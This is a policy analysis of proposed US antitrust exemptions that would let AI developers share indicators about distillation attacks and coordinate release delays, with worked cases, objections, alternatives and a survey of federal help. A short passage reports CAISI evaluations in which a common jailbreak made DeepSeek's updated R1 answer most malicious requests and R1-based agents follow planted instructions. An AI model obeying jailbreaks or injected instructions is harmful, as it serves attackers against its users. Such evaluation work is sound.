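An article published by Lawfare in March suggested copying the cybersecurity exemption. In June, Latta proposed a similar idea as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment appears in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Schiff and Banks filed a revised version in the Senate, printed in the Congressional Record for July 13. Ten days later the four sponsors introduced the separate bill.

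| | Latta's amendment, June 18 | Schiff and Banks' amendment, July 13 | Separate bill, July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation named under foreign misuse | No | No | Yes |
| What the delay clause protects | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Same as June | Coordinating and making agreements |
| Who gets notice of a delay | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division |
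| "Insubstantial part" of what | The use of the information or assistance | The information or assistance | The whole action |
| Who can remove protection | Attorney General or FTC, by their own finding | Attorney General, by their own finding | A court |

The last row probably matters most to developers. Under Latta's amendment, the exemption disappeared if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the companies were not acting in good faith or were "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The agencies did not have to persuade a court first. The amendment did not limit the consequences to injunctions, so an agency's finding could have exposed the companies to private suits for triple damages.

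If developers had begun exchanging indicators with the government's encouragement, a new Attorney General who disliked the arrangement could have declared it unreasonable, and the developers might have lost their protection for past exchanges. The July 23 bill requires the government to argue its case in court, which makes the exemption more reliable but abuse harder for officials to stop.

The FTC also lost its role and would not get notice of a delay. It could still bring an ordinary antitrust case, but the companies could raise the exemption as a defence. The DOJ probably couldn't pass the notices to the FTC for such a case, because it may use them only to seek injunctions under the bill.

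The change to the delay clause broadened the exemption. Latta's amendment protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate their strategies, but it did not clearly protect any agreement they might reach. The July 23 bill protects the agreement too. The sponsors also narrowed some of the risks. For example, they removed "national economic security" from the effects that count under the infrastructure item, and self-improving AI now has to create a "substantial" risk instead of a "reasonable" one.

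### Three cases

No court has interpreted the bill, so the results below are a reading of its text. Conduct outside the exemption may still be lawful under ordinary antitrust rules.

| What the developers do | Result under the bill |
|---|---|
| Two exchange indicators for accounts they suspect a Chinese laboratory of using | Protected |
| The same two exchange indicators for a suspected American distiller | Probably not protected, unless it creates another covered risk |
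| Five receive the same warning and each decides alone to cut off a reseller | No exemption needed for the decisions |
| Five agree to cut off a reseller | Not protected by the sharing clause, unclear under the delay clause |
| Three delay a release after notifying the DOJ | Protected if they can prove their purpose |
| Three delay a release without notice | Not protected |

#### Two developers exchange account indicators

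Developer A finds 300 accounts that share a few dozen payment cards and a set of proxy servers. Their requests resemble those in an earlier campaign by a Chinese laboratory. Developer A sends the card fingerprints and proxy addresses to Developer B's fraud team, which checks its own accounts and reports what it finds.

This is the conduct the sharing clause fits best. The information relates to unauthorised access that may benefit China, and A and B are using it to investigate. They don't need to notify anyone. If the accounts turn out to belong to a customer who wasn't distilling, such as the dating-app studio, A and B should still be protected as long as their suspicion was sincere.

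Companies could lose the exemption's protection by sharing too much detail. For example, company A might want to tell company B that each account costs $200 a month and receives answers worth $3,000. The bill excludes exchanges of "price or cost information" and makes no exception for published prices. A could avoid the problem by reporting how many requests the accounts sent and leaving B to work out the rest. Telling B about a private discount, or what it costs A to answer a request, would be a much more serious mistake.

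#### Five developers cut off the same reseller

Suppose A gives four other developers evidence about a reseller. The sharing clause protects this disclosure, and the developers need no exemption to close the reseller's accounts if each decides for itself whether to do so.

If all five developers instead promise each other to refuse the reseller, that looks like a boycott, and the sharing clause does not permit "boycotting". They would have to defend the promise under ordinary antitrust law, with the uncertainty that the bill was supposed to remove.

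The developers might instead rely on the delay clause by notifying the DOJ and describing their promise as an agreement to limit the "use" of AI. They would have a real argument, because the bill excludes boycotts from the sharing clause but not from the delay clause, and courts often treat such a difference as deliberate. *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, an announcement from Representative George Whitesides' office, also refers to companies coordinating their responses with other model developers.

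There are good arguments on the other side. Courts usually read antitrust exemptions narrowly, and "limiting the use of AI" more naturally describes a restriction on the technology than a refusal to serve one business. The sponsors may have left the exclusions out of the delay clause because a joint delay always restricts competition to some extent. Their summary also lists boycotts as unprotected. The developers' lawyers would probably advise their clients to decide separately.

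The result matters most to lawful aggregators. An aggregator with thousands of honest users could lose all five suppliers at once because one user turned out to be a distiller, and it would have good reason to sue. A reseller that runs on stolen cards is unlikely to sue, because a lawsuit could reveal its customers. Congress could settle the question by extending the ban on boycotts to the delay clause, or by stating when developers may jointly refuse a customer who has committed fraud.

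#### Three developers delay a release

In the last example, three developers plan to release new models in March. They find that distillers can still extract the models' hidden reasoning, so they agree to wait until June while they improve their defences. The engineers' case rules out a public-safety defence under current law, but the delay clause expressly covers such agreements if the developers notify the DOJ first.

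They would still have to prove that reducing a covered risk was their exclusive purpose. That could be difficult because each developer would get three more months of sales from its current model without competing against a better one from the other two, and a developer that was behind schedule would get time to catch up. A customer waiting for the new models could sue and ask for internal messages about both advantages.

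The developers would need to show that the delay helped to prevent distillation. Distillers can move to a new model within a day, as MiniMax did, so if the model came out unchanged, waiting three months would only postpone the problem. Test results showing that the new defences worked, and a promise to release as soon as they did, would help to prove that security was the reason for the delay. An agreement to release all three models on the same day would be harder to justify on security grounds, because the developers could finish their defences at different times.

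### Progress in Congress

The bill is S. 5105 in the U.S. Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House of Representatives. The House version has nine sponsors, six Republicans and three Democrats, and went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. In late August, the bill tracker FastDemocracy listed no further House action. The bill's supporters include Google, the software industry's trade association, the health sector's information sharing centre and Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety.

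The sponsors also tried to use the defence bill, because Congress passes one almost every year and members often attach unrelated measures to it. Latta offered his amendment in June, and the House passed its defence bill on July 22, the day before the sponsors introduced the separate bill. Schiff and Banks filed their amendment on July 13. It was "ordered to lie on the table", which in the Senate means it was available for later consideration, not that senators had rejected it.

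Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption was no longer certain by then.

The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. The House published its version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences. It is unconfirmed whether either version includes the AI exemption.

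If the defence bill doesn't include the proposed exemption, its sponsors have very little time to pass it separately, because bills that haven't passed expire when this Congress ends in early January. They would then have to introduce it again. The delay clause may be the harder part to pass. The Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" a separate request from AI companies for a broad exemption that would have let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But the White House promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation, so it might accept a bill with only the sharing clause.

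## Objections to the exemption and the alternatives to it

Critics of an antitrust exemption for AI developers say that it could shelter a cartel, that it would protect the largest companies from competition, and that developers don't need it. Most worry about agreements to slow AI development, which the bill's delay clause would permit, and have said much less about fraud teams comparing records of stolen payment cards.

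### Shelter for a cartel

A shared list of suspects could become a list of businesses that no developer will serve. Aggregators are especially exposed because they offer each developer's model next to cheaper ones, which makes it easy for customers to switch. A developer that disliked this could report an aggregator as a suspected route for distillers and expect other developers to cut it off. The bill would not protect a report made in bad faith, but the aggregator would have to learn of the report and sue.

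Honest mistakes could also do a lot of damage. Suppose a company uses five developers' models, and each developer wrongly flags 0.1% of its honest customers. If the errors are independent and the developers don't share their flags, the company has almost no chance of losing all five suppliers. But if all five automatically close any account that one of them flags, its chance of losing everything is

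$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

or about one in 200. The best protection is for each developer to decide for itself, and the bill encourages this because its sharing clause doesn't cover boycotts. If the other four developers check the report against their own records, and each wrongly confirms one mistake in ten, all four will do so only once in 10,000 cases. Real errors would overlap more than this, since a set of benchmark questions looks suspicious to everyone, but the company would still be much more likely to keep a supplier.

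Agreements to delay releases are harder to defend, because customers wait longer for better models while developers keep selling the old ones. Ryan Baasch of the White House argued in March that the AI market was competitive, pointing to "at least five frontier AI labs" whose models overtook each other every week, as Bloomberg Law reported. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson made a similar argument in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). An agreement to release models less often would weaken the competition that both officials praised.

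One reply is that these companies are too competitive to form a cartel. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, compares the idea to the oil exporters' cartel and writes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg "certainly wants no part of one". A lasting cartel of all the leading developers is therefore unlikely, but three of them could still harm customers with a single three-month delay. The same rivalry would make developers reluctant to share information about distillers, even if the law allowed it.

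A well-designed safety agreement could also make it easier to run a cartel. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses a proposal under which a developer whose model fails a safety test would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until somebody fixed the problem. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is little antitrust risk, but also little reason to expect the others to stop. A formal agreement would need penalties for breaking it and ways to check compliance. Cartels need the same things, because they tend to collapse when members can cheat in secret.

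The bill's conditions seem adequate for exchanging card fingerprints but are rather weak for an agreement to hold back products, which could last indefinitely without customers knowing.

### Protection for the largest companies

The Trump administration's October remark about "moat-digging", or building a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out, was about the AI companies' request to Congress and federal regulators for permission to slow development together, Law360 reported. That month, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a *Washington Monthly* article. They also proposed a way to structure AI safety talks until Washington provides "real leadership", so they evidently think useful talks can go ahead without an exemption.

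A slowdown protects the leading companies only if it slows their competitors too. If only three leaders paused, smaller developers would catch up. Anthropic itself has warned that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors catch up", in a passage that Felstead quotes. The leaders would gain far more if the government also made it expensive for newcomers to enter the market, for example by requiring a licence. Ferguson therefore has some reason to be suspicious of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

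Sharing threat indicators could favour large companies in another way. If the Frontier Model Forum's six members warn only each other, distillers may move to smaller developers, which would face more attacks without any warnings. The bill lets small companies take part but doesn't require anyone to include them.

But unclear law also favours large companies. a16z (2026), a venture capital firm, told the antitrust agencies that an investigation can be extremely costly even when the conduct is lawful, so a small company's only rational choice may be to abandon a useful collaboration. a16z has an interest in the matter because it invests in start-ups, but it is right about the imbalance. A two-person aggregator probably can't pay for a legal opinion on an exchange of card fingerprints, as Google can.

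The administration's position depends on what the companies want to do together. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports remarks by Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, a week before the White House promised to help the companies coordinate against distillation. Assefi said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". This suggests that the administration would not accept every exchange of information just because the companies called it security. However, the administration has most sharply criticised agreements to limit development.

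### Whether developers need an exemption

The third objection is that genuine security cooperation is already lawful. Felstead and Miller both think existing law leaves considerable room for it. A former FTC general counsel argues in a comment for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, that collaboration in AI can promote competition under the existing analysis. Felstead also points out that the agencies don't open investigations merely because competitors are working together, since investigations consume a lot of resources.

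Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane, who support the bill, respond in Just Security that the agencies' guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, that a business review can take months, and that the bill's conditions would prevent abuse. They are not neutral, because their Law Reform Institute drafted an exemption in 2025, had input on the current bill and appears on Senator Schiff's list of its supporters.

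The International Center for Law & Economics adds that the worst effects of legal uncertainty are invisible, because they consist of collaborations that never happen. This is plausible but hard to test. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have feared attention from regulators. But a company also has an obvious commercial reason to keep an unreleased model from its main competitor, so the choice of public models doesn't show which reason applied.

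Schnabel and Crane are right that guidance can't stop a private lawsuit. But a private plaintiff has to show harm to competition, not just to itself. A single customer who lost an account after a mistaken warning would usually struggle to do that, while an aggregator that lost all its suppliers would have a better case.

The bill wouldn't reliably stop these lawsuits early either, because developers would have to prove they qualified for the exemption. But it would help them win some cases they might otherwise lose, and give cautious lawyers a clearer reason to approve an exchange. The benefit is modest for card fingerprints, which are already fairly safe to share.

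### The Chamber of Commerce's panel

On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers to a question about AI safety. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. Only a few wanted to leave the law entirely as it was, and at least one would have accepted either an exemption or guidance.

The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel. It describes the members as leading experts from "across a wide political spectrum", but it published their answers without names and did not say how many held each view. The results are useful mainly for the reasons the experts gave, since readers cannot tell how well the panel represents antitrust lawyers in general.

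The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked how antitrust law should treat competing AI companies that agree that safety requires "slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities". It did not ask about distillation or threat indicators, so the answers are better evidence against the bill's delay clause than against its sharing clause.

Some of the experts' reasons would apply to both. One said there was no need to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions". Another worried that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete, and preferred guidance because the agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily. A company deciding whether to join an exchange may see that flexibility as a disadvantage, given what happened to the agencies' old guidelines.

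### An exemption for threat indicators alone

Congress could avoid most of this criticism, including the charges of "moat-digging" and forming an "AI OPEC", by passing the sharing clause without the delay clause. Developers could then exchange card fingerprints and proxy addresses and tell each other how distillers extract hidden reasoning, but the law would give them no new protection for holding back a model.

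However, the objection that the law is unnecessary would become stronger, because threat indicators are among the safest things for competitors to share. An exemption for delays would change the law much more and do more harm if companies abused it.

Developers would also lose protection for joint defences, such as an agreement to shorten their reasoning summaries. That seems acceptable, because each developer would still have its own reason to adopt a defence that worked, and customers could switch if a developer hid too much.

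A narrower bill would not satisfy people who oppose antitrust exemptions on principle, and it would not solve the problems of mistaken reports and excluded competitors. Congress could address these two problems by setting conditions on how developers share information.

### Other ways to permit sharing

The agencies and Congress have several alternatives to the bill. The table rates how well each would work for exchanging threat indicators. The ratings are judgements, and the times are rough estimates.

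| Option | Speed | Certainty | Protection from private suits | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Months | Moderate, since agencies can withdraw it | None | Low |
| Fast business review letter | Weeks, if the DOJ gives it priority | High for the DOJ's current view of one plan | None | Low |
| Neutral clearing house | Months to set up, then minutes | Moderate | None by itself | Low if it only reports matches |
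| Standards body | Often years | Moderate | Limited | Moderate, since large companies may dominate |
| Agreement under government supervision | Months | High within the approved plan | Strong | Moderate, since officials may favour some companies |
| Direct regulation | Often years | High for conduct the law requires | Strong for that conduct | Moderate, since large companies may shape the rules |
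| Narrow statute with an expiry date | Up to Congress, then immediate | High until it expires | Strong | Low to moderate |

#### Guidance and review letters

The DOJ and FTC could publish guidance without waiting for Congress. While they work on it, they have told businesses to review the statutes and case law themselves, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. That is little help to a small company without an antitrust lawyer. Ferguson may want to offer more help, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

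Felstead also suggests that the DOJ invite developers to request a business review, which would reduce their fear that asking might start an investigation. One of the Chamber's experts wanted "prompt (!)" answers from the agencies, though another had little confidence that the agencies would perform well. A favourable letter about a standing exchange could cover thousands of later warnings, as long as the companies kept to the plan they described.

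#### A neutral clearing house

An independent clearing house could compare the developers' information without showing it to their competitors. In the earlier example of one stolen card, each of the three developers could send it a code for every card and the number of accounts that used that card. The clearing house would add up the counts for each card, find 36 accounts on one of them, and alert all three developers. None of them would learn how many customers the others had.

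The codes would need a secret key that the developers shared with each other but not with the clearing house. Without that key, anybody who stole the codes could recover the card numbers by trying every possibility. Six digits of a 16-digit card number identify the issuer and the last is a check digit calculated from the others, which leaves only a billion possibilities for each issuer, and a computer can try them all in minutes.

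A clearing house doesn't remove the antitrust risk, because courts can treat companies that coordinate through a middleman as if they had agreed directly. It should therefore report matches and let each developer decide how to respond. The planned AI information sharing centre could do this. Writing in ProMarket, Madhavi Singh fears that Glasswing, a consortium through which Anthropic and other technology companies use AI to look for security flaws, could become a front for a cartel. She mentions the planned centre and agency guidance as alternatives to unsupervised cooperation.

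#### A standards body

One of the Chamber's experts proposed using a standards organisation, which could agree on a common format for threat indicators, or on the checks that a reseller should carry out before it serves a customer. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a standards organisation that notifies the government faces only single damages in an antitrust suit, but this limit doesn't cover the companies that take part.

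Large companies can also misuse safety standards. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited more than 200 people to join a fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model code. A plastic conduit maker sued and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. AI developers could similarly set a standard that requires resellers to run checks only a large cloud company could afford.

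#### Agreements under government supervision

Felstead briefly mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Companies that carry out an approved agreement can get a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in August 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic.

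This approach might suit distillation attacks well, since the government already describes them as a national security problem. It would protect developers from private suits without a new law, and officials would supervise the meetings. But officials would have a lot of influence over which companies took part, and an administration could exclude a developer it disliked.

#### Direct regulation

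Congress could also require developers to take certain measures. A company that obeys a legal duty isn't conspiring with its competitors, so the antitrust problem largely disappears. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution for pauses, though the least likely in the near term. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue more generally that a few entrenched companies control the technology behind AI applications. They say rules set in advance would probably work better than antitrust cases afterwards. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred such rules, because major developers' own incentives do not keep the public safe.

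To counter distillation, the law could require a developer that finds a stolen payment card to report it to a clearing house. That would help smaller developers as well as the Forum's members, and no developer could withhold a report to protect its revenue. But every developer would have to pay for the reporting system, and a fixed rule could quickly become outdated as distillers changed their methods.

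#### A narrow statute

Felstead supports an exemption modelled on the cybersecurity law but rejects a general exemption for AI developers. He suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which currently excludes agreements to restrict output, to allow joint pauses. These would be permitted only in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered weakness in a model, and only through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". Such a process would be much harder to abuse than the bill's delay clause.

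An expiry date would make Congress look at the results before it renewed an exemption. But an unrelated political dispute could put the exemption at risk, as one has repeatedly done to the 2015 cybersecurity law. Congress could reduce this risk by ordering an independent review a year before the expiry date and by continuing to protect existing exchanges for several months afterwards.

### Limiting abuse

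Whatever legal route developers use, they should write down the purpose of their cooperation and check regularly that it still applies. PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays* reports advice to connect each restriction to a stated purpose, because an initially reasonable restriction can become "stale". Threat indicators can become stale too. An honest company that gets a proxy address after a reseller gives it up could lose its accounts because of an old warning. Warnings could expire after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless someone has seen new abuse.

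A developer that clears a customer should also have to tell everyone it warned about that customer. Otherwise the customer could win an appeal with developer A but remain under suspicion at B and C. The bill doesn't require such corrections.

Smaller developers and aggregators should be able to join on published conditions that don't depend on their size. Alden Abbott's idea of denying a safe harbour to groups that exclude others without good reason would give the large companies an incentive to admit smaller ones. However, distillers might also try to join, perhaps through a shell company like the one MiniMax allegedly used. A clearing house could give new members alerts about their own accounts, but wait to share detection methods until it had checked who owned those members.

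Outsiders could help find abuse that the members don't report. A public observer, perhaps from a consumer group, could read the minutes and look for discussions of prices or release dates. Researchers could receive anonymous records after a delay, showing how many warnings turned out to be wrong and whether aggregators that competed with the members received a disproportionate number of them. Without the delay, distillers could use the records to learn which of their accounts developers had already found.

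## What government can contribute

Government can give developers information they can't easily find themselves, such as who owns a reseller's servers, whereas an antitrust exemption would only let them compare what they already know. Government can also write guidance for companies too small to have a security team, and test the models that distillers build. Some of this help has begun, but much of it is still only proposed in bills and plans.

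| Kind of help | Who gives it | Authority | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence about distillers | NSA, FBI and the agency CISA | Existing powers, guided by a White House memo | Begun, with one public advisory |
| Centre for pooling reports | Department of Homeland Security | 2025 AI Action Plan | Still a proposal in June, opening unconfirmed |
| Confidential channel for developers' reports | Commerce Department | House bill H.R. 8283 | Proposed |
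| Guidance on distillation attacks | NIST, the federal standards institute | AI Cyber Defense Act | Proposed |
| AI security playbook | NSA | Advanced AI Security Readiness Act | Proposed |
| Tests of Chinese models | CAISI, which is part of NIST | Existing powers | Under way |
| Measuring what distillation adds | CAISI | Existing powers would probably do | Suggested by outside experts |

### The April memorandum

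Most of the government's current help stems from National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), which Michael Kratsios sent to federal agencies on April 23. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments: to tell American AI companies about the distillers, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) quotes the first commitment as covering "the tactics employed and actors involved".

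This was a policy memorandum, as The Next Web reported, and only Congress could have given the agencies new powers or money. The White House did not respond when ASIS International, an association of security professionals, asked how it would work with companies, the association reported in *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*.

Critics found the plan weak. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) called the measures reasonable but predicted that they wouldn't stop the attacks. They reminded him of the ineffective steps the United States had taken during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He also regretted that Kratsios had left out controls on chip exports. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, objected in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the memo gave no detail on how officials would hold anyone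 accountable.

These are fair criticisms of the memo as a deterrent, but it deserves more credit as a plan for sharing information. An AI developer that learns which accounts belong to Alibaba can close them the same day. That puts it in a better position than most victims of theft, such as a manufacturer that learns who copied its designs but can't get them back.

### What a company can do with the advisory

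The memo's most visible result came four and a half months later, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory on September 8. Anthropic probably learned very little from it, because the company had already described MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude model and the reseller with more than 20,000 accounts. SecureWorld notes that the agencies pointed to industry disclosures about such networks, so some of the advisory's information had come from the companies.

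A small aggregator would get more out of the document. The NSA, CISA and FBI give the full legal names of most of the accused companies, such as Shanghai Jieyue Xingchen Intelligence Technology for StepFun, and the aggregator can search its customer and payment records for those names. The agencies also marked the document as free to share, so the aggregator can show it to its bank or cloud provider to explain why it is asking about a customer.

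The advisory also gives companies a common vocabulary. SecureWorld reports that the advisory matches the distillers' methods to entries in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and describes four methods that the catalogue lacks, including automatically removing information that could identify a request's sender and using software to choose the cheapest route to a model. Companies that use the same labels can more easily tell whether they face the same campaign.

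Companies can't use any of this to decide which accounts to close today. SecureWorld's detailed coverage describes tactics and warning signs but mentions no list of current proxy addresses or stolen cards. A public list would go out of date quickly anyway, because distillers would read it too.

The agencies' third recommendation was that developers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare their records, which worries the companies' lawyers. SecureWorld points out that the advisory doesn't specify who should organise this or what legal protection participants would have. A company that shared indicators could at least cite the advisory in court as evidence that it did so for security reasons.

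The agencies may also have had a diplomatic purpose. Gizmodo noted that the United States and China were about to hold talks on AI security and said this probably explained the advisory's timing. A diplomatic motive needn't make the advisory less accurate, but developers need warnings while a campaign is running, regardless of when talks are scheduled.

### Warnings about particular accounts

In June, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed more specific help in *China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026). It wants the NSA to tell developers and cloud companies who is behind anonymous credentials, which servers and businesses the resellers use, and how different campaigns coordinate.

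Some of this work doesn't require an intelligence agency. In April, investigators for a House committee reported that programmers had made about 11,000 modified copies of two open-source relay programs that resellers use, according to ASIS International. The investigators also found shops on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, that sold access to Claude, and top listings showed 50,000 transactions. CNAS researchers scanned the internet for installations of two relay programs, One-API and New-API, and found disproportionate numbers in Hong Kong and Singapore.

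A developer could follow up such leads itself by buying access from one of the shops, sending a distinctive request, and searching its own logs for the account the request came through.

Intelligence agencies can learn things a test purchase would not reveal, such as who owns a shell company or when a laboratory plans to change resellers. CNAS suggests copying the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which shares threat information with defence contractors, mostly in unclassified form. Unclassified sharing would suit AI companies, because few have staff with security clearances or rooms approved for classified material. CNAS also suggests that the government sponsor clearances for a small number of security staff at the major developers and cloud companies, so that they can receive information officials can't declassify.

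The need to protect its sources would still limit what the NSA could do. Suppose it learns from an intercepted message that 60 servers belong to a reseller working for Alibaba. It can pass on the addresses without explaining how it got them. But if all 60 servers lose access to Claude the same evening, the reseller may guess that its messages are being intercepted, and the NSA may lose its source. The agency will sometimes prefer to wait, and by the time it shares the addresses, the reseller may have moved to other servers.

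Secret warnings can also harm honest customers. If the NSA wrongly lists a customer's server, the developer can't examine the NSA's evidence or explain it to the customer. The agencies do make mistakes, as the advisory's confused dates for DeepSeek's training show. A developer should therefore treat a government warning as a reason to check its own records, and close the account only if it finds supporting evidence there.

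### A centre for pooling reports

The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security to lead an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), like the centres that banks and electricity companies already have. CNAS still described the centre as a proposal in June 2026, and whether it has since opened is unconfirmed.

CNAS sees the AI-ISAC as a general meeting point for government and industry. It thinks developers, cloud companies and aggregators should handle the daily exchange of account data in a faster forum of their own, modelled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members share hashes of terrorist videos and images so that others can remove the same material. This division is sensible, because the government's automated system for cyber threats has worked poorly. But hashes are less useful for prompts, which distillers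 can easily vary, so the forum would have to rely more on account and network data.

An AI-ISAC that worked with banks could have one advantage over a developers' forum. Banks are often the first to learn that a card is stolen, and an early warning could stop a distiller from using the card to open accounts.

The White House has started related work on a different problem, cybersecurity. In July it announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share information about vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). On November 12 a US AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Reports of break-ins at power companies may be important, but they won't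 help AI developers such as OpenAI find resellers' accounts.

CISA, the agency with the most experience of this work, was absent from the White House's AI task force in October (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). It was still absent a month later, and experts warned that the task force could stumble in its dealings with critical infrastructure operators (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). CISA also lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so it might struggle to run a new centre even if the White House asked it to.

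A report published in August recommended that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency, which would give AI companies access to a range of federal services (CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026)). Giving CISA more duties would not help much unless it also had more staff.

H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would give developers another way to report attacks, through a voluntary, confidential channel to the Commerce Department. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, much of which is about sanctions, by 43 votes to 0 in April. IAPS points out that the bill doesn't expressly let Commerce pass these reports to other agencies. If Commerce couldn't share them, the NSA might be looking for a reseller that a developer had already identified to Commerce.

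### Guidance from NIST and the NSA

CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (October 22, 2026) reported on the AI Cyber Defense Act, sponsored by Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, the Democrat who also co-sponsored the antitrust exemption. Under the bill, NIST would define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would also hold a roundtable with companies on using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

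The definition could have more influence than the standards. Developers might copy it into their contracts, and a court might consult it when deciding whether a customer had done anything unusual. If NIST based the definition on false identities and ban evasion, it would not affect ordinary distillation, but a definition based on breaking the terms of service could officially label honest researchers as attackers.

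The bill defines an "entity of concern" as any organisation headquartered in one of the four countries or acting under the direction of a company there. Moonshot and DeepSeek clearly qualify, whereas under the antitrust bill developers might have to argue about whether the Chinese state controls the two companies or benefits from their work. NIST's director could also add names to the list. That is an odd power for a standards institute that depends on companies' willingness to work with it, since a foreign developer that feared being listed might stop cooperating with NIST on other subjects.

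The bill would partly duplicate other work. Kratsios had already promised best practices, the September advisory contains some, and H.R. 8283 would have the Commerce Department publish more. One good document would be enough. CNAS would have CAISI write it for smaller, specialised developers such as World Labs and Chai Discovery, which distillers may target but lack strong defences. The document could explain how to verify business customers, limit their request rates and notice unusual patterns. CNAS says it should leave out details of detection methods that distillers could use to plan their next campaign.

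The NSA playbook proposed in the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would give unclassified advice on protecting model weights, securing networks and guarding against disloyal employees, according to Congress.wiki's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*. PYMNTS reports that it covers AI systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. Distillers never access the weights, so the playbook wouldn't keep them out even if a company followed it perfectly. The advice on employees could help indirectly, since an employee might tell a distiller how the company's detectors work.

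### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without their makers' cooperation. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, the updated R1 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American comparison models answered 8%. In another test, agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work as agents built on the American models.

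These results fit both Kratsios's memo and Anthropic's claim that safeguards don't survive distillation. Kratsios wrote that distilled models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" without matching the original's full performance, according to Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026). But DeepSeek also had less computing power than the American companies and may have spent less on safety, which would produce the same pattern without any distillation.

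CAISI's position in the Commerce Department is another reason for caution. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, used the evaluation to argue that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The measurements may be sound, but the department that published them also promotes American technology. CAISI also has no basis in statute, so a later administration could close it or change its purpose. *Tech bills of the week* describes a bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell that would give it one.

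### Measuring what distillation adds

To find out how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities, CAISI would have to train models as well as test them. Sokhansanj proposes such a study, with questions about dangerous abilities, safeguards, existing open-weight models and which kinds of access to a model matter most.

A basic version would need three student models. All would start from the same base model and train on the same prompts for the same length of time, and only the source of the answers would differ.

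| Student | Source of its training answers |
|---|---|
| A | People, or the student's own earlier attempts |
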